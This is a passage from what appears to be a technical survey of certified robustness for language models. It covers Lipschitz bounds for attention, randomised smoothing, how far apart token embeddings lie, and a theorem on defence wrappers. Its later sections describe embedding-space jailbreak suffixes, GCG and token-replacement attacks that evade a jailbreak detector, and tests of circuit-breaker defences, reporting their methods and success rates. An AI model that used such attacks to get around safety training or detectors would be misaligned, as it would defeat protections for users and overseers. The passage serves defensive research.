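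These products are valid upper bounds, but they can be far above the true Lipschitz constant. They are exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, one layer might multiply the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer might multiply the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product bound is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. A 32-layer network made of sixteen such pairs has a product bound of 10³² and a true constant of 1.

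Trained models aren't that tidy, but as *Chaos in reason* found, they don't multiply perturbations steadily from layer to layer either.

### Why attention has no global constant

Multiplying the components' Lipschitz bounds gives a bound for the whole network only if every component has one, and standard attention does not. To update a token, attention multiplies its vector by a learned "query" matrix and every token's vector by a learned "key" matrix, then takes the dot product of the query with each key. Softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1. The output is the weighted average of the tokens' vectors, multiplied by a learned "value" matrix. The input vectors therefore determine the weights used to average them.

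Kim and colleagues show what goes wrong with one-dimensional tokens. Let xᵢ = 0. Its dot product with every other token is then zero, so all N tokens get the same weight and the output is their plain mean. If xᵢ moves slightly, the weights shift towards tokens on one side. The rate at which the output changes is

a × (variance of the tokens) + 1/N

where a is a fixed number that depends on the query and key matrices. The variance can be as large as anyone likes, so the rate has no limit.

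With a = 1 and the three tokens 0, 1 and −1, the rate is 2/3 + 1/3 = 1. If the outer tokens are at 100 and −100, the rate is about 6,667, and moving the middle token by 0.0001 moves its output by about 0.67. Kim and colleagues also show that the rate remains unbounded when bias terms are added to the queries and keys.

Their alternative, L2 attention, multiplies both tokens by the same matrix and replaces the dot product with minus the squared distance between the results. A token's distance to itself is then always zero, so it gives itself the highest possible score and gives distant tokens almost no weight. In the example with outer tokens at 100 and −100, the middle token would almost ignore them, and moving it slightly would change its output by about the same amount. If the query and key matrices could differ, a token might lie equally far from two widely separated keys and split its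 weight evenly between them, so the variance could again grow without limit. Kim and colleagues prove that L2 attention with a shared matrix has a global Lipschitz constant. Their bound for n tokens grows as log n in the largest-coordinate norm and as √n log n in the Euclidean norm.

Most large models still use dot-product attention. In practice, a normalisation step rescales every token's vector just before attention, so Castin and colleagues treat the inputs as having a maximum length R that depends only on the model's parameters. But normalisation can greatly amplify small changes when the entries of a token's vector are nearly equal, or nearly zero in some designs, because it enlarges tiny differences to a standard size. Software limits this amplification by adding a small number inside the normaliser's square root. If that number is 10⁻⁶, the limit is a factor of 1,000 before any learned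 rescaling. A bound for the whole model has to include this factor each time the model normalises.

### Tokens of bounded size

Language models that generate text use masked attention, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. For one masked attention head (attention layers run several in parallel) and n tokens no longer than R, Castin and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant is at most

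√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n)

Here V is the value matrix, A combines the query and key matrices, and the norm of each is its largest singular value. For fixed R, the bound grows as √n, so having four times as many tokens about doubles it.

A simple case explains the square root. If most tokens put nearly all their attention weight on one token, then moving that token by 1 moves most of the n outputs by about 1 each. The Euclidean length of the combined change is about √n, although no single output has moved by more than about 1. Part of the growth therefore comes from measuring the whole sequence at once.

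The rest of the bound is large even for short prompts. Castin and colleagues' estimates for trained BERT and GPT-2 models imply that R²‖A‖ is at least of the order of 100 to 1,000. At R²‖A‖ = 100, with 100 tokens and a value matrix of norm 1, the bound for one head is about 1,700, far above the 10 assumed earlier for a whole layer.

Castin and colleagues then measured the constant on real text. They used passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, and computed σ₁ for individual attention layers in two versions of BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights. σ₁ grew roughly as n^(1/4), so going from 10 to 100 tokens would raise it by a factor of about 1.8, compared with 3.2 if it grew as √n.

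They also constructed sequences of vectors on which σ₁ did grow as √n, by placing one vector at one point and all the others at another. So no bound that holds for all inputs can grow more slowly than √n, though ordinary text seems to stay well away from this worst case. The constructed vectors were about as long as those from real text for the BERT models, but had to be several times longer for the random GPT-2.

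In a trained GPT-2, however, the constant could grow faster than √n even on real text. Castin and colleagues suggest that the lengths of the normalised vectors changed with the length of the passage, which would break the assumption of a fixed R. Their measurements also cover only single attention layers and at most 100 tokens, so they are weak evidence about whole models with long prompts.

### Softmax and the spread of attention

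Attention uses softmax to compute its weights, so a tighter bound for softmax tightens the bound for attention. Researchers had often assumed a Lipschitz constant of 1 for softmax. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the constant is 1/2 in every ℓp norm, including the Euclidean and largest-coordinate norms.

The core of the proof is a bound on the Jacobian of softmax. For output probabilities s₁, …, sₙ, this matrix has sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) on the diagonal and −sᵢsⱼ elsewhere. The absolute values in row i add up to 2sᵢ(1 − sᵢ), which is at most 1/2. The largest row sum is the matrix's gain in the largest-coordinate norm, so that gain is also at most 1/2. Because the matrix is symmetric, a standard inequality extends this bound to the other norms.

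The constant cannot be any lower. Nair perturbed attention scores from real prompts and found ratios of up to 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3-8B. Even with this improvement, the bound for a deep model remains very large. At best, the improvement would halve every layer's bound, so the overall bound for 32 layers, each bounded by 10, would fall from 10³² to 5³², or about 2 × 10²².

Softmax reaches a gain of 1/2 only when two tokens share nearly all the weight equally. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, used this fact to get a local bound that depends on how a model spreads its attention on a given input. Their bound on the softmax gain for a row is p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the row's two largest weights. The bound is 0.5 when two tokens get half the weight each, but 0.03 when one token gets 0.98 and the next 0.01. It is also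 small when attention is spread thinly, for example 0.005 when 196 tokens get equal weight.

Let g be the largest softmax gain in any row, P the matrix of attention weights and X the array of input vectors. The local constant of one attention head is then at most

‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ g)

In the worst case, this bound can grow in proportion to n, faster than the bound from Castin and colleagues. But Yudin and colleagues also tested it on 5,000 images, using a large vision transformer that splits each image into 196 patches and treats them as tokens. They found it considerably tighter than earlier bounds because g was usually small.

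They also turned the bound into a training method called JaSMin, which penalises the logarithm of the softmax gain. This pushes each row of attention towards either a single token or an even spread. Another version penalises a ratio of two such gains and leaves more room for even spreads. In vision transformers trained to classify images, JaSMin considerably reduced σ₁ for almost the whole model, so the effect carried through the layers.

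JaSMin improved robustness only modestly. On the CIFAR-100 image set, the unmodified model classified 91.05% of images correctly. With perturbations of up to 2/255 per pixel, its accuracy fell to 27.47% against four steps of projected gradient descent and 2.10% against AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks. The first version of JaSMin raised these two figures to 32.58% and 3.62%, but lowered accuracy on clean images to 88.83%. The second version kept the clean accuracy but raised the two figures only to 30.29% and 2.45%.

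Yudin and colleagues did not test language models. The second version of their penalty would need changes to work in one, because masked attention gives the first few tokens too few others to attend to, which makes the penalty infinite at those positions.

### From a constant to a certified radius

Given a valid Lipschitz bound L and a logit margin, a certified radius follows in a few lines. Suppose the function from embeddings to logits is L-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm. A perturbation δ then changes the logits by a vector Δ of length at most L‖δ‖. The margin between the top token and any rival changes by the difference of two coordinates of Δ, which is at most √2 times the length of Δ. (The worst case raises one logit and lowers the other by the same amount.) The top token therefore stays on top as long as

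‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 L)

With a margin of 2 and L = 100, the certified radius is 2/141.4, or about 0.014. This radius limits the total change across the whole prompt, so if an attacker perturbs 100 tokens equally, the guarantee covers a shift of only 0.0014 in each. The average margins of 0.54 to 0.98 that Islam and colleagues measured would give radii of 0.004 to 0.007 at the same L. Whether any of these distances is large enough to reach another token depends on how the embeddings are spaced. With L = 10³², the radius is about 10⁻³², so small that adding it to a typical embedding coordinate would not change the stored number.

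The formula uses the margin and the constant together, and neither is informative alone. Dividing all of a model's logits by 1,000 would make its constant 1,000 times smaller, but the margin would shrink equally and the radius would stay the same. A large margin can also fall to zero over a short distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows this for ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier, whose margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 picture disappeared within a distance of about 0.07. A classifier built to have a constant of 1 lost its margin much more slowly and had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same picture.

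Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A confidently wrong model gives the same wrong answer throughout the certified radius. Likewise, if a model already complies with a harmful request, a certificate only proves that small perturbations won't stop it.

A further problem for language models is that the formula covers only one token. Certifying a greedy reply of 200 tokens requires finding a radius for each of the 200 choices and using the smallest. A single near-tie between two harmless words brings that smallest radius almost to zero. Requiring identical text is therefore much stricter than is necessary for safety, and it makes more sense to certify a single decision, such as whether a classifier flags a prompt as harmful.

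### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without any bound on the model's own Lipschitz constant. It works for any score g between 0 and 1, such as a score that is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't. The smoothed score ĝ(x) is the average of g(x + noise), where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. If x moves a short distance, the new distribution of noisy inputs mostly overlaps with the old one, so the two averages can't differ by much, however erratic g is.

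The precise statement uses Ψ⁻¹, the function that converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that Ψ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Ψ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. After this conversion, the smoothed score is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ. Brau and colleagues show that the certified radius for smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, follows directly:

radius = (σ/2)(Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B))

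Here p_A and p_B are the smoothed probabilities of the most likely and second most likely outcomes. With σ = 0.003, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.0038.

The method works with any model, including those whose output jumps when they switch between components, and its formula doesn't depend on depth. It also benefits from models tolerating random perturbations better than worst-case ones of the same size. At d = 4096, noise with σ = 0.003 moves each token by about 0.19, which is 50 times the certified radius in this example. The smoothed score is useless unless the model still performs well under this noise. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed system, so a developer who serves the original model gets no protection from it.

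The main drawback is the computation required. Nobody can calculate ĝ exactly for a real model. It has to be estimated from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Suppose a model refuses in all of 1,000 noisy trials. With 99.9% confidence, its true refusal probability is then at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 0.0074 at σ = 0.003. With 100,000 refusals out of 100,000, the radius is only 0.011. If g depends on the full reply, each trial requires generating and judging a reply, and the trials must be repeated for every prompt a user sends.

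### Transformers with small constants by design

Developers can build a model to have a small Lipschitz bound from the start, instead of proving a bound for a finished model. Newhouse and colleagues did this for transformers with up to 145 million parameters. They removed normalisation, because its gain can be large, and divided attention scores by a larger number than usual. After every training step, they capped the size of the embeddings and limited the largest singular value of each weight matrix.

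They also replaced x + block(x) with a weighted average, which in a network of N layers is (N − 1)/N times x plus 1/N times block(x). If every block has a constant of 1, the whole stack's constant is then at most 1. Even 32 blocks with constants of 10 would give a bound of only about 2,800, because each block multiplies the bound by 1 + 9/32. But the bound for an attention block rises with the size of its inputs, which can grow from layer to layer unless the limits on the weights are very strict.

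The effect on accuracy was severe. The table shows how often the larger models predicted the next token of internet text correctly.

| Limit on each weight matrix | Bound on the whole model | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ matched the standard one only after training on four times as much text. On the much smaller task of predicting Shakespeare's text, a model with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy and had a lower loss than a published baseline, though that baseline may not have been well tuned. So transformers can work with small Lipschitz constants, but so far only on easy problems.

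Newhouse and colleagues think the bound of 10²⁶⁴ is probably very loose, because that model's activations stayed small, reaching at most 160 over 393,000 tokens. This evidence is indirect, since small activations can still change quickly when the input changes. Measuring σ₁ on real prompts would be a more direct check.

Even the bound of 10 can't go straight into the formula for the certified radius, because the bound is stated in terms of a vector's root-mean-square size, which is its Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. For a model with 1,000 coordinates per embedding and 50,000 logits, the Euclidean constant for a perturbation of one token would be up to √50, or about 7, times larger.

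Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness to attacks only on small image classifiers. They compared two, with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, that were both about 45% accurate on clean images. An attacker needed larger perturbations to fool the classifier with the lower bound. This supports the idea that limiting the Lipschitz constant helps, though both classifiers were weak even without an attack.

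Brau and colleagues, who reviewed ten years of this work, know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design for images. They consider Lipschitz methods for transformers better suited to keeping training stable than to certification. They point to one approach designed for text, in which the certificate covers up to a certain number of edits to the input, such as insertions and deletions, instead of a distance between vectors. This is much closer to what a text attacker can do.

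Certificates can also be wrong because of software errors. Brau and colleagues describe a check of GloRo, a well-known program for certifying image classifiers, that found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, GloRo certified a model as robust on 98.42% of test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on many of them. A common method for computing top singular values approaches the answer from below, so stopping it too early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Rounding is another source of error, because the proofs assume exact arithmetic.

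### A large bound, a large constant and an attack

A model that is easy to attack with small perturbations must have a large Lipschitz bound. The converse, which people often assume, does not hold. If a perturbation δ changes the top token, the true constant must be at least margin / (√2 ‖δ‖), since otherwise the certificate would have ruled the change out. For the ResNet-56 picture, this gives a constant of at least 10.2 / (√2 × 0.07), or about 103, so any valid upper bound must be at least that large.

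A large upper bound doesn't imply a large true constant. The network with a bound of 10³², for example, has a true constant of 1. To prove that the true constant is large, a researcher has to find two inputs whose outputs differ by far more than the inputs do, or measure a large σ₁ at some input. Islam and colleagues did this for Llama without an upper bound.

A large true constant doesn't imply a successful attack either. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 makes the constant 1,000 times larger without changing any greedy choice. The constant may also come from inputs that no prompt produces, like the artificial sequences that Castin and colleagues built. Conversely, a model with a constant of 1 is still open to attack where its margin is tiny or the attacker can use large perturbations. Showing that an attack exists requires producing the perturbation and checking the reply, which must be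 harmful for the attack to count as a jailbreak.

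## The spacing of tokens compared with the size of perturbations

A harmful vector close to a prompt's embeddings would be evidence of a harmful rewording only if some other text had embeddings about as close. Token embeddings are usually much too far apart for that.

### Measured distances between tokens

BERT-tiny, a very small language model, has 30,522 token embeddings. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* measured how far each one lies from its nearest neighbour, defining distance as the largest difference in any coordinate. The median distance was 0.106, 80% of the distances were between 0.072 and 0.134, and the closest pair was 0.030 apart. The paper's guarantees for this model cover radii of 0.001 to 0.002, which is 3% to 7% of the smallest distance and 1% to 2% of the median.

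Thapliyal compared perturbation radii with the distances between words in a toy classifier for toxic comments, which represents each word by 32 numbers. The distances measured were between words and their misspellings (with a character dropped), between synonyms, and between antonyms. A radius of 0.0001 was well below the average distance for a typo. A radius of 0.001 reached only the closest synonyms, and reaching a broader range of them took a radius of 0.005.

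Most of the guarantees stop holding before that point. One version of the classifier was trained so that the effect of each word fades as the classifier processes later words. At a radius of 0.0001, its output was provably stable for 59% of correctly classified comments. This fell to 26% at 0.001 and 13% at 0.002. For the other version, which did not have this training, the figures were 41%, 0.3% and zero.

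Thapliyal treats the comparison as a rough guide to scale, not as a certificate against token swaps. One stated reason is that a swap changes a single position, while the guarantee allows every position to change at once. But this makes the guarantee stricter than a single swap requires. The certificate covers any replacement word within the radius, even if every word in the text is replaced this way. The limitation is that few words have a replacement that close. The toy vocabulary is also a poor guide to the tokens of a real language model.

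Some tokens have embeddings that are unusually close together. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out that most models have separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front of it, such as "hi" and " hi", and that the two embeddings are often close. The embeddings of some punctuation marks and special tokens are often close too. Swaps between such tokens are the most likely to fit inside a small radius, but they rarely change the request in a prompt.

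### Reading a perturbed prompt back as text

Projection to tokens replaces each vector with the nearest embedding in the vocabulary, so that a person could type the result. This recovers the original prompt if each perturbed vector is still closest to its original token. Let x be the embedding of the original token, y that of another token, and D the distance between them. The perturbed vector x + δ is closer to y than to x only if the component of δ in the direction from x to y is larger than D/2. Movement at right angles to that direction adds the same amount to the squared distance from each token, so it doesn't affect which is nearer.

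If a model has d = 4096 and its embedding entries are independent Gaussians with standard deviation 0.02, the difference between two token embeddings has a standard deviation of 0.02 × √2 ≈ 0.028 in each coordinate. The distance between the embeddings is then about 0.028 × √4096 ≈ 1.8, and the halfway point is about 0.9 from each.

Now add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.003 to every coordinate. Each token moves by about 0.19, but this movement is spread over 4096 dimensions, and its component towards any particular token has a standard deviation of only 0.003. With 128,000 other tokens in the vocabulary, the largest of these components is at most about

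0.003 × √(2 ln 128,000) ≈ 0.015

The perturbation is sixty times too small to move any token's embedding closer to a different token's embedding than to its original one. Replacing each perturbed embedding with the nearest token therefore recovers the original text.

An attacker who chooses the direction can do better than random noise, but a perturbation of length 0.19 aimed straight at another token still covers only about a fifth of the distance to the halfway point between the two tokens. Random noise would need a standard deviation of at least 0.19 per coordinate to change the nearest token, which is more than nine times the size of the embedding entries.

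Trained embeddings are spaced less evenly than independent random numbers would be. If this vocabulary's embeddings were random, nearly all pairs of tokens would be the same distance apart, and even the closest of the 8 billion pairs would be separated by about 1.7. In BERT-tiny, the closest pair is less than a third as far apart as the median token and its nearest neighbour. The result for random noise still has a wide margin, because noise of 0.003 per coordinate can turn one token into another only if the two lie within about 0.03 of each other, a sixtieth of the typical distance. For a perturbation of length 0.19 in a chosen direction, the limit is 0.38, so close pairs like "hi" and " hi" could matter.

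Whether a perturbation can reach another token also depends on the scale of the embeddings. If their entries had a standard deviation of 0.002, typical tokens would be only 0.18 apart. A perturbation of length 0.19 could then reach another token, though random noise of the same length would still not come close to one.

If noise of this size makes a model comply with a harmful request, the vectors that cause this lie in the empty space between tokens, and a person using a text interface can't enter them. Some other text might have the same effect, because very different inputs can lead to similar states in a model's later layers. But the vectors' closeness to the original prompt is no reason to expect that such a text exists, or that it would be similar to the prompt if it did.

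### What a guarantee around one prompt covers

A certified radius protects against another text only if that text's embeddings fall within the radius. In BERT-tiny, a radius of 0.002 around a prompt contains no other text. The guarantee can still be useful against an attacker who changes the embeddings directly, but it doesn't rule out any attack made by typing different text.

Guarantees would have to be far stronger to cover changes to the text. In the imaginary model above, swapping one typical token moves the prompt by 1.8. With a logit margin of 2, the formula for the certified radius covers this swap only if the model's Lipschitz constant is below 2/(√2 × 1.8), or about 0.8. Swapping ten tokens moves the prompt by 1.8 × √10 ≈ 5.7, which lowers the limit to 0.25. A useful model could hardly meet such limits for every prompt and every swap, because a single word such as "not" can reverse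 the correct answer. A sensible guarantee for text has to specify which changes should not affect the answer, and distance between embeddings is a poor way to specify them.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* also tested the two attention heads in BERT-tiny's first layer on regions spanned by paraphrases, using five paraphrases for each of three sentences. Within a radius of 0.002 around a single sentence, both heads passed every stability check. Across the paraphrase regions, the most attended token provably stayed the same in 43% to 57% of cases for one head and 0% to 57% for the other. The difference between the heads therefore appeared only when the inputs included real rewordings. These results concern attention, not the model's final answer, and a failed proof doesn't show that the attention changed.

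### Token swaps as changes to the weights

Chen and colleagues address token swaps indirectly, in a paper mainly about a model's weights. They added Gaussian noise to all the weights and tracked the model's scores on tests of safety, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The scores barely changed up to a certain amount of noise, then collapsed beyond it. The paper calls the flat region a basin. Chen and colleagues then applied randomised smoothing to the weights, which gives a guarantee for a model that adds fresh noise to its weights before it answers.

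A token swap can be described as a change to the weights. Suppose a prompt contains the token e, and someone overwrites e's row in the embedding matrix with the embedding of another token, e′. The model then receives exactly the same vectors from the original prompt as it would have received from the prompt with e′ in place of e. The size of this weight change is the distance between the two embeddings. (The trick replaces every occurrence of e at once, so it doesn't directly describe changing one occurrence of a repeated word.)

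The guarantee for weights therefore becomes a bound for swaps:

safety score after the swaps ≥ Ψ(Ψ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

Here p is the smoothed safety score before the swaps, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and D is the square root of the sum of squared distances between each token and its replacement. As before, Ψ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, and Ψ turns it back.

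Chen and colleagues use Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, as their example, with σ = 0.003. Its smoothed safety score on the harmful requests in AdvBench was at least 0.9. They count a response as safe if a detector scores it above 0.5. For a prompt that starts at 0.9, the bound stays above 0.5 only while D is less than 0.003 × 1.28, or about 0.0038. If Qwen's tokens were spaced like those in the imaginary model, a typical swap would be about 470 times this limit. An appendix gives σ as 0.03 instead, which would raise the limit to 0.038, but a typical swap would still be nearly fifty times the limit.

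The model remained mostly safe under random noise of 0.003 on each of its more than 7 billion weights, a change with a total length of about 250. The guarantee against worst-case changes covers a much shorter length, 0.0038.

Chen and colleagues call the bound a heuristic analysis that considers only the model's first layer, and they describe full certification over tokens as intractable. They also exclude attacks that greatly change the number of tokens or use random capital letters to make the tokenizer split words differently. They acknowledge that only a small fraction of swaps are close enough to have a negligible effect.

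They also argue that larger models, which have wider basins, are more resistant to jailbreaks. The basin of Qwen2.5-32B was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7B model, but doubling a limit of 0.0038 brings hardly any more tokens within reach. The bound therefore gives little support to the claim that larger models are more resistant to text attacks.

They also argue in the opposite direction, that sensitivity to small changes helps explain why jailbreaks work. They reason that a small change to the weights in the worst direction ruins a model's behaviour, and because the embedding matrix can produce any vector, some change to the input must have the same effect. But the matrix can produce any vector only by mixing tokens from across the vocabulary, for example 0.7 of one and −0.2 of another, whereas a text prompt has exactly one whole token in each position. The argument therefore shows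 a weakness to embedding-space attacks, but doesn't show that a text prompt can exploit it.

### Counting edits

Counting edits is a more natural way to measure changes to text than measuring the distance between embeddings. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. It also works for texts of different lengths, unlike the distance between two arrays of embeddings.

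When distance is counted in edits, local sensitivity in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* is the largest change in the output distribution after one edit. If each edit shifts the output by at most L, on a scale from 0 to 1, then ε edits shift it by at most Lε. With L = 0.05, for example, three edits shift it by at most 0.15.

Much of the theory of Lipschitz constants also applies to text edits, because it needs only a way to measure distance. Luo and colleagues describe LipsLev, a 2024 method for training convolutional text classifiers. It divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, measured in edits, so the whole classifier has a constant of at most 1. If the gap between the two highest class scores can change by at most 1 per edit, a text with a gap of 2.5 keeps its label under any two edits. Brau and colleagues note that one forward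 pass is enough to find this guaranteed number of edits.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses an edit-based version of randomised smoothing for text classifiers and finds that, for a fixed number of edits, the guarantee is weakest when all of them are substitutions. A substitution both lowers the lower bound on the smoothed score and raises the upper bound, while insertions and deletions have a partly compensating effect.

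Token edits have no gradient or Jacobian, because a researcher can't make a fraction of an edit and so can't shrink the step until the model looks linear. But each text has a finite number of neighbours. A 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 128,000 has about 5.2 million texts within one edit, which a tester could check in full, and more than 10 trillion within two.

A few edits to the text can also change the embeddings a lot. Inserting one token at the start of a prompt moves every later token down one row in the embedding array, so almost every row changes. One mistyped character can make the tokenizer split a word into several unfamiliar pieces. A robustness guarantee for small embedding perturbations therefore doesn't imply one for small numbers of edits, or the reverse.

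*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* proves a limit on the success of attacks restricted to a set number of edits. Let R be the share of prompts on which no allowed edit can change a system's decision. If the system makes no harmful decisions on unedited prompts, these attacks succeed on at most 1 − R of prompts, because a successful attack has to change the decision. With R = 0.95, the limit is 5%. If the system already fails on 2% of unedited prompts, the limit rises to 7%.

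The thesis places jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in text that a model reads) outside this limit, because they usually change the prompt by more than the allowed amount. It also leaves open how to prove a similar limit for models that write free text, because its measure for such models averages the changes in token probabilities along a single reference reply. A small average doesn't rule out a much larger change in the probability of some other, harmful reply.

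### The defense trilemma

Some arguments that defences must fail also rely on continuity. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) study wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. They assume a continuous score f for how harmful the model's behaviour is on each prompt, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. They also assume that the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts. They prove that if a wrapper's rewrites change gradually as the prompt changes, it cannot both leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every prompt safe.

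The proof is easiest to follow in one dimension. Suppose each prompt is a number from 0 to 1, its harm score is that number, and τ = 0.5. The wrapper leaves safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, and 0.5 is not below the threshold. A wrapper that sends everything from 0.5 upwards to 0 would work, but it is discontinuous at 0.5.

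Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with the program Lean, but the proofs' assumptions don't fit text. Token sequences are separate points with nothing between them, so their space isn't connected, and every function on it is continuous. The paper itself gives a counterexample with two prompts, one safe and one unsafe, in which the wrapper sends both to the safe one. The same approach works for any number of prompts if the wrapper sends every unsafe prompt to one fixed safe prompt. The hard part is recognising the unsafe prompts, which is a different problem from the one in the theorem.

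Bhatt and colleagues offer two ways to apply the result to text. The first fits a continuous function through the scores of real prompts, which is always possible for a finite number of prompts. The theorem then applies to this function and to any continuous wrapper on the larger space. But the point where the wrapper must fail may be a vector that no text produces, so the wrapper could still handle every prompt that a person can type.

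Bhatt and colleagues also prove a separate theorem for finite sets, which does hold for text. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe, it must send at least two different prompts to the same result, because when it turns an unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt v, it also leaves v as v. An ordinary filter does this on purpose when it replaces a harmful request with a harmless one. Bhatt and colleagues accept that such a defence works by losing this information, and they don't consider the loss a failure.

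The original theorem is more relevant to a wrapper that acts on embeddings, because arrays of a fixed size form a connected space. The theorem still requires a continuous harm score. The average harm of randomly sampled replies can be continuous, but a verdict on one greedy reply jumps whenever the top token changes. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only a failure exactly at the threshold, which is harmless if the model politely refuses there. A stronger version guarantees a region of unsafe inputs, but only if the harm score rises steeply enough compared with how far the wrapper can lower it.

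A simulation in the same paper shows how much the theorem's conclusion depends on the wrapper being continuous. Bhatt and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 Turbo on prompts arranged in a grid by how indirect the request was and how strongly it appealed to authority. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. They then simulated wrappers that jump to other cells. Jumps of one step left 55 cells unsafe, jumps of three steps left 29, and jumps of eight steps left none. These wrappers aren't continuous, so eliminating every unsafe cell doesn't contradict the theorem. However, the simulation only moved points on a grid, while a real wrapper would have to rewrite the prompts.

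### Text attacks far from the prompt

Because tokens are far apart, a model's resistance to small perturbations also does not prove that it will resist rewording. Replacing 20 typical tokens in the imaginary model moves the prompt by about 8, so a model could be stable within 0.2 of every harmful request and still comply with a reworded version.

Thapliyal's tests of a jailbreak detector include both kinds of attack. The detector is larger than the toy classifier, reads the token embeddings of Mamba-130M, a small language model, and flags prompts that score above zero. An embedding-space attack on 20 harmful requests, with a total Euclidean radius of 0.5, lowered the average score only from 3.681 to 3.675, and the detector still flagged all 20 requests. If the score kept falling at that rate, an attacker would need a perturbation about 600 times larger to reach zero.

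Attacks that replaced tokens one at a time, in ten steps, did far better. Of 30 harmful requests, 93% got past the detector when the attacker could see only its scores, and all did when the attacker could also compute gradients. The detector's response to small perturbations had not indicated that these attacks would succeed.

The tests counted an attack as a success when the detector's score fell below zero. Such an attack is not necessarily a jailbreak, because a short request with several words replaced may no longer ask for anything harmful. The same attacks failed completely on requests wrapped in longer jailbreak templates. According to Thapliyal, the signs of harm in those requests were spread over too many tokens for a few replacements to remove.

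## What happens when a model's input vectors are attacked directly

Someone who runs an open-weight model can give it input vectors that don't match any token, so the distance to the nearest rewording of a prompt doesn't limit them. Researchers call several different experiments with this kind of access "embedding attacks". Some let an optimiser choose vectors of any size. Some optimise changes to the prompt's own vectors but keep them close to their starting values. Others add random noise, without optimisation, until the model gives a harmful reply. The success rates from these experiments aren't comparable, and only the experiments that keep the changes small give direct evidence that a harmful vector exists near a prompt.

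### Vectors of any size

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) tested at length the attack they had proposed a year earlier. They left the request's embeddings and the model's weights unchanged and appended a suffix of extra vectors, which didn't have to correspond to any words. They optimised the suffix with repeated gradient-sign steps to make the model begin its reply affirmatively, without projecting the vectors back to within a set radius.

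The requests came from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests with its own judge model. Schwinn and colleagues generated replies at 20 points during each optimisation and counted the attack as a success if the judge marked any of the 20 as harmful. By this measure, the attack succeeded on every request for all five models in their main comparison and for the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

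Text attacks on the same five models did less well. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to search for a suffix made of real tokens, succeeded on 65.5% of requests for Vicuna-7B, an older chat model, but on only 7.5% for Llama 2. One text attack reached 100% on three models, but it needs a handwritten template for each model. On average, the embedding-space attack took a little over a second per request, while the text attacks took between 3 and 37 minutes.

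A single suffix can also work on requests that weren't used to optimise it. Schwinn and colleagues optimised one suffix on half of the requests and tested it on the other half, where it succeeded on 91.6% of requests for Llama 2. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 to stop refusing, which gave a success rate of 88.8% after 50 training steps. The suffix reached the same level after 9 steps and required no examples of harmful text.

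Most of the replies were fluent. Their perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, was lower with the attack than without it. For Llama 2, a lower attack loss was associated with considerably more toxic replies, which supports the premise that lowering the loss leads to harm. This support is limited because the toxicity classifier's threshold was low (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1) and nobody checked whether the answers were correct.

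The vectors could be any size, so the results are not evidence about small changes. In an earlier version of the paper, Schwinn and colleagues left open whether more robust models need larger perturbations.

### The circuit-breaker re-evaluation

In 2024 one defence seemed to work even against this attacker. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that their internal vectors while producing harmful text become perpendicular to those of the original model. The vectors for harmless text stay roughly the same. If a prompt gets past the model's refusal, the harmful reply should become incoherent.

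Zou and colleagues reported that circuit breakers reduced the success rate of an embedding-space attack on HarmBench requests from 92.1% to 15.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 80.4% to 9.6% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the test with three changes to the attack:

- They replaced ordinary gradient descent, which was very sensitive to the step size, with gradient-sign steps.
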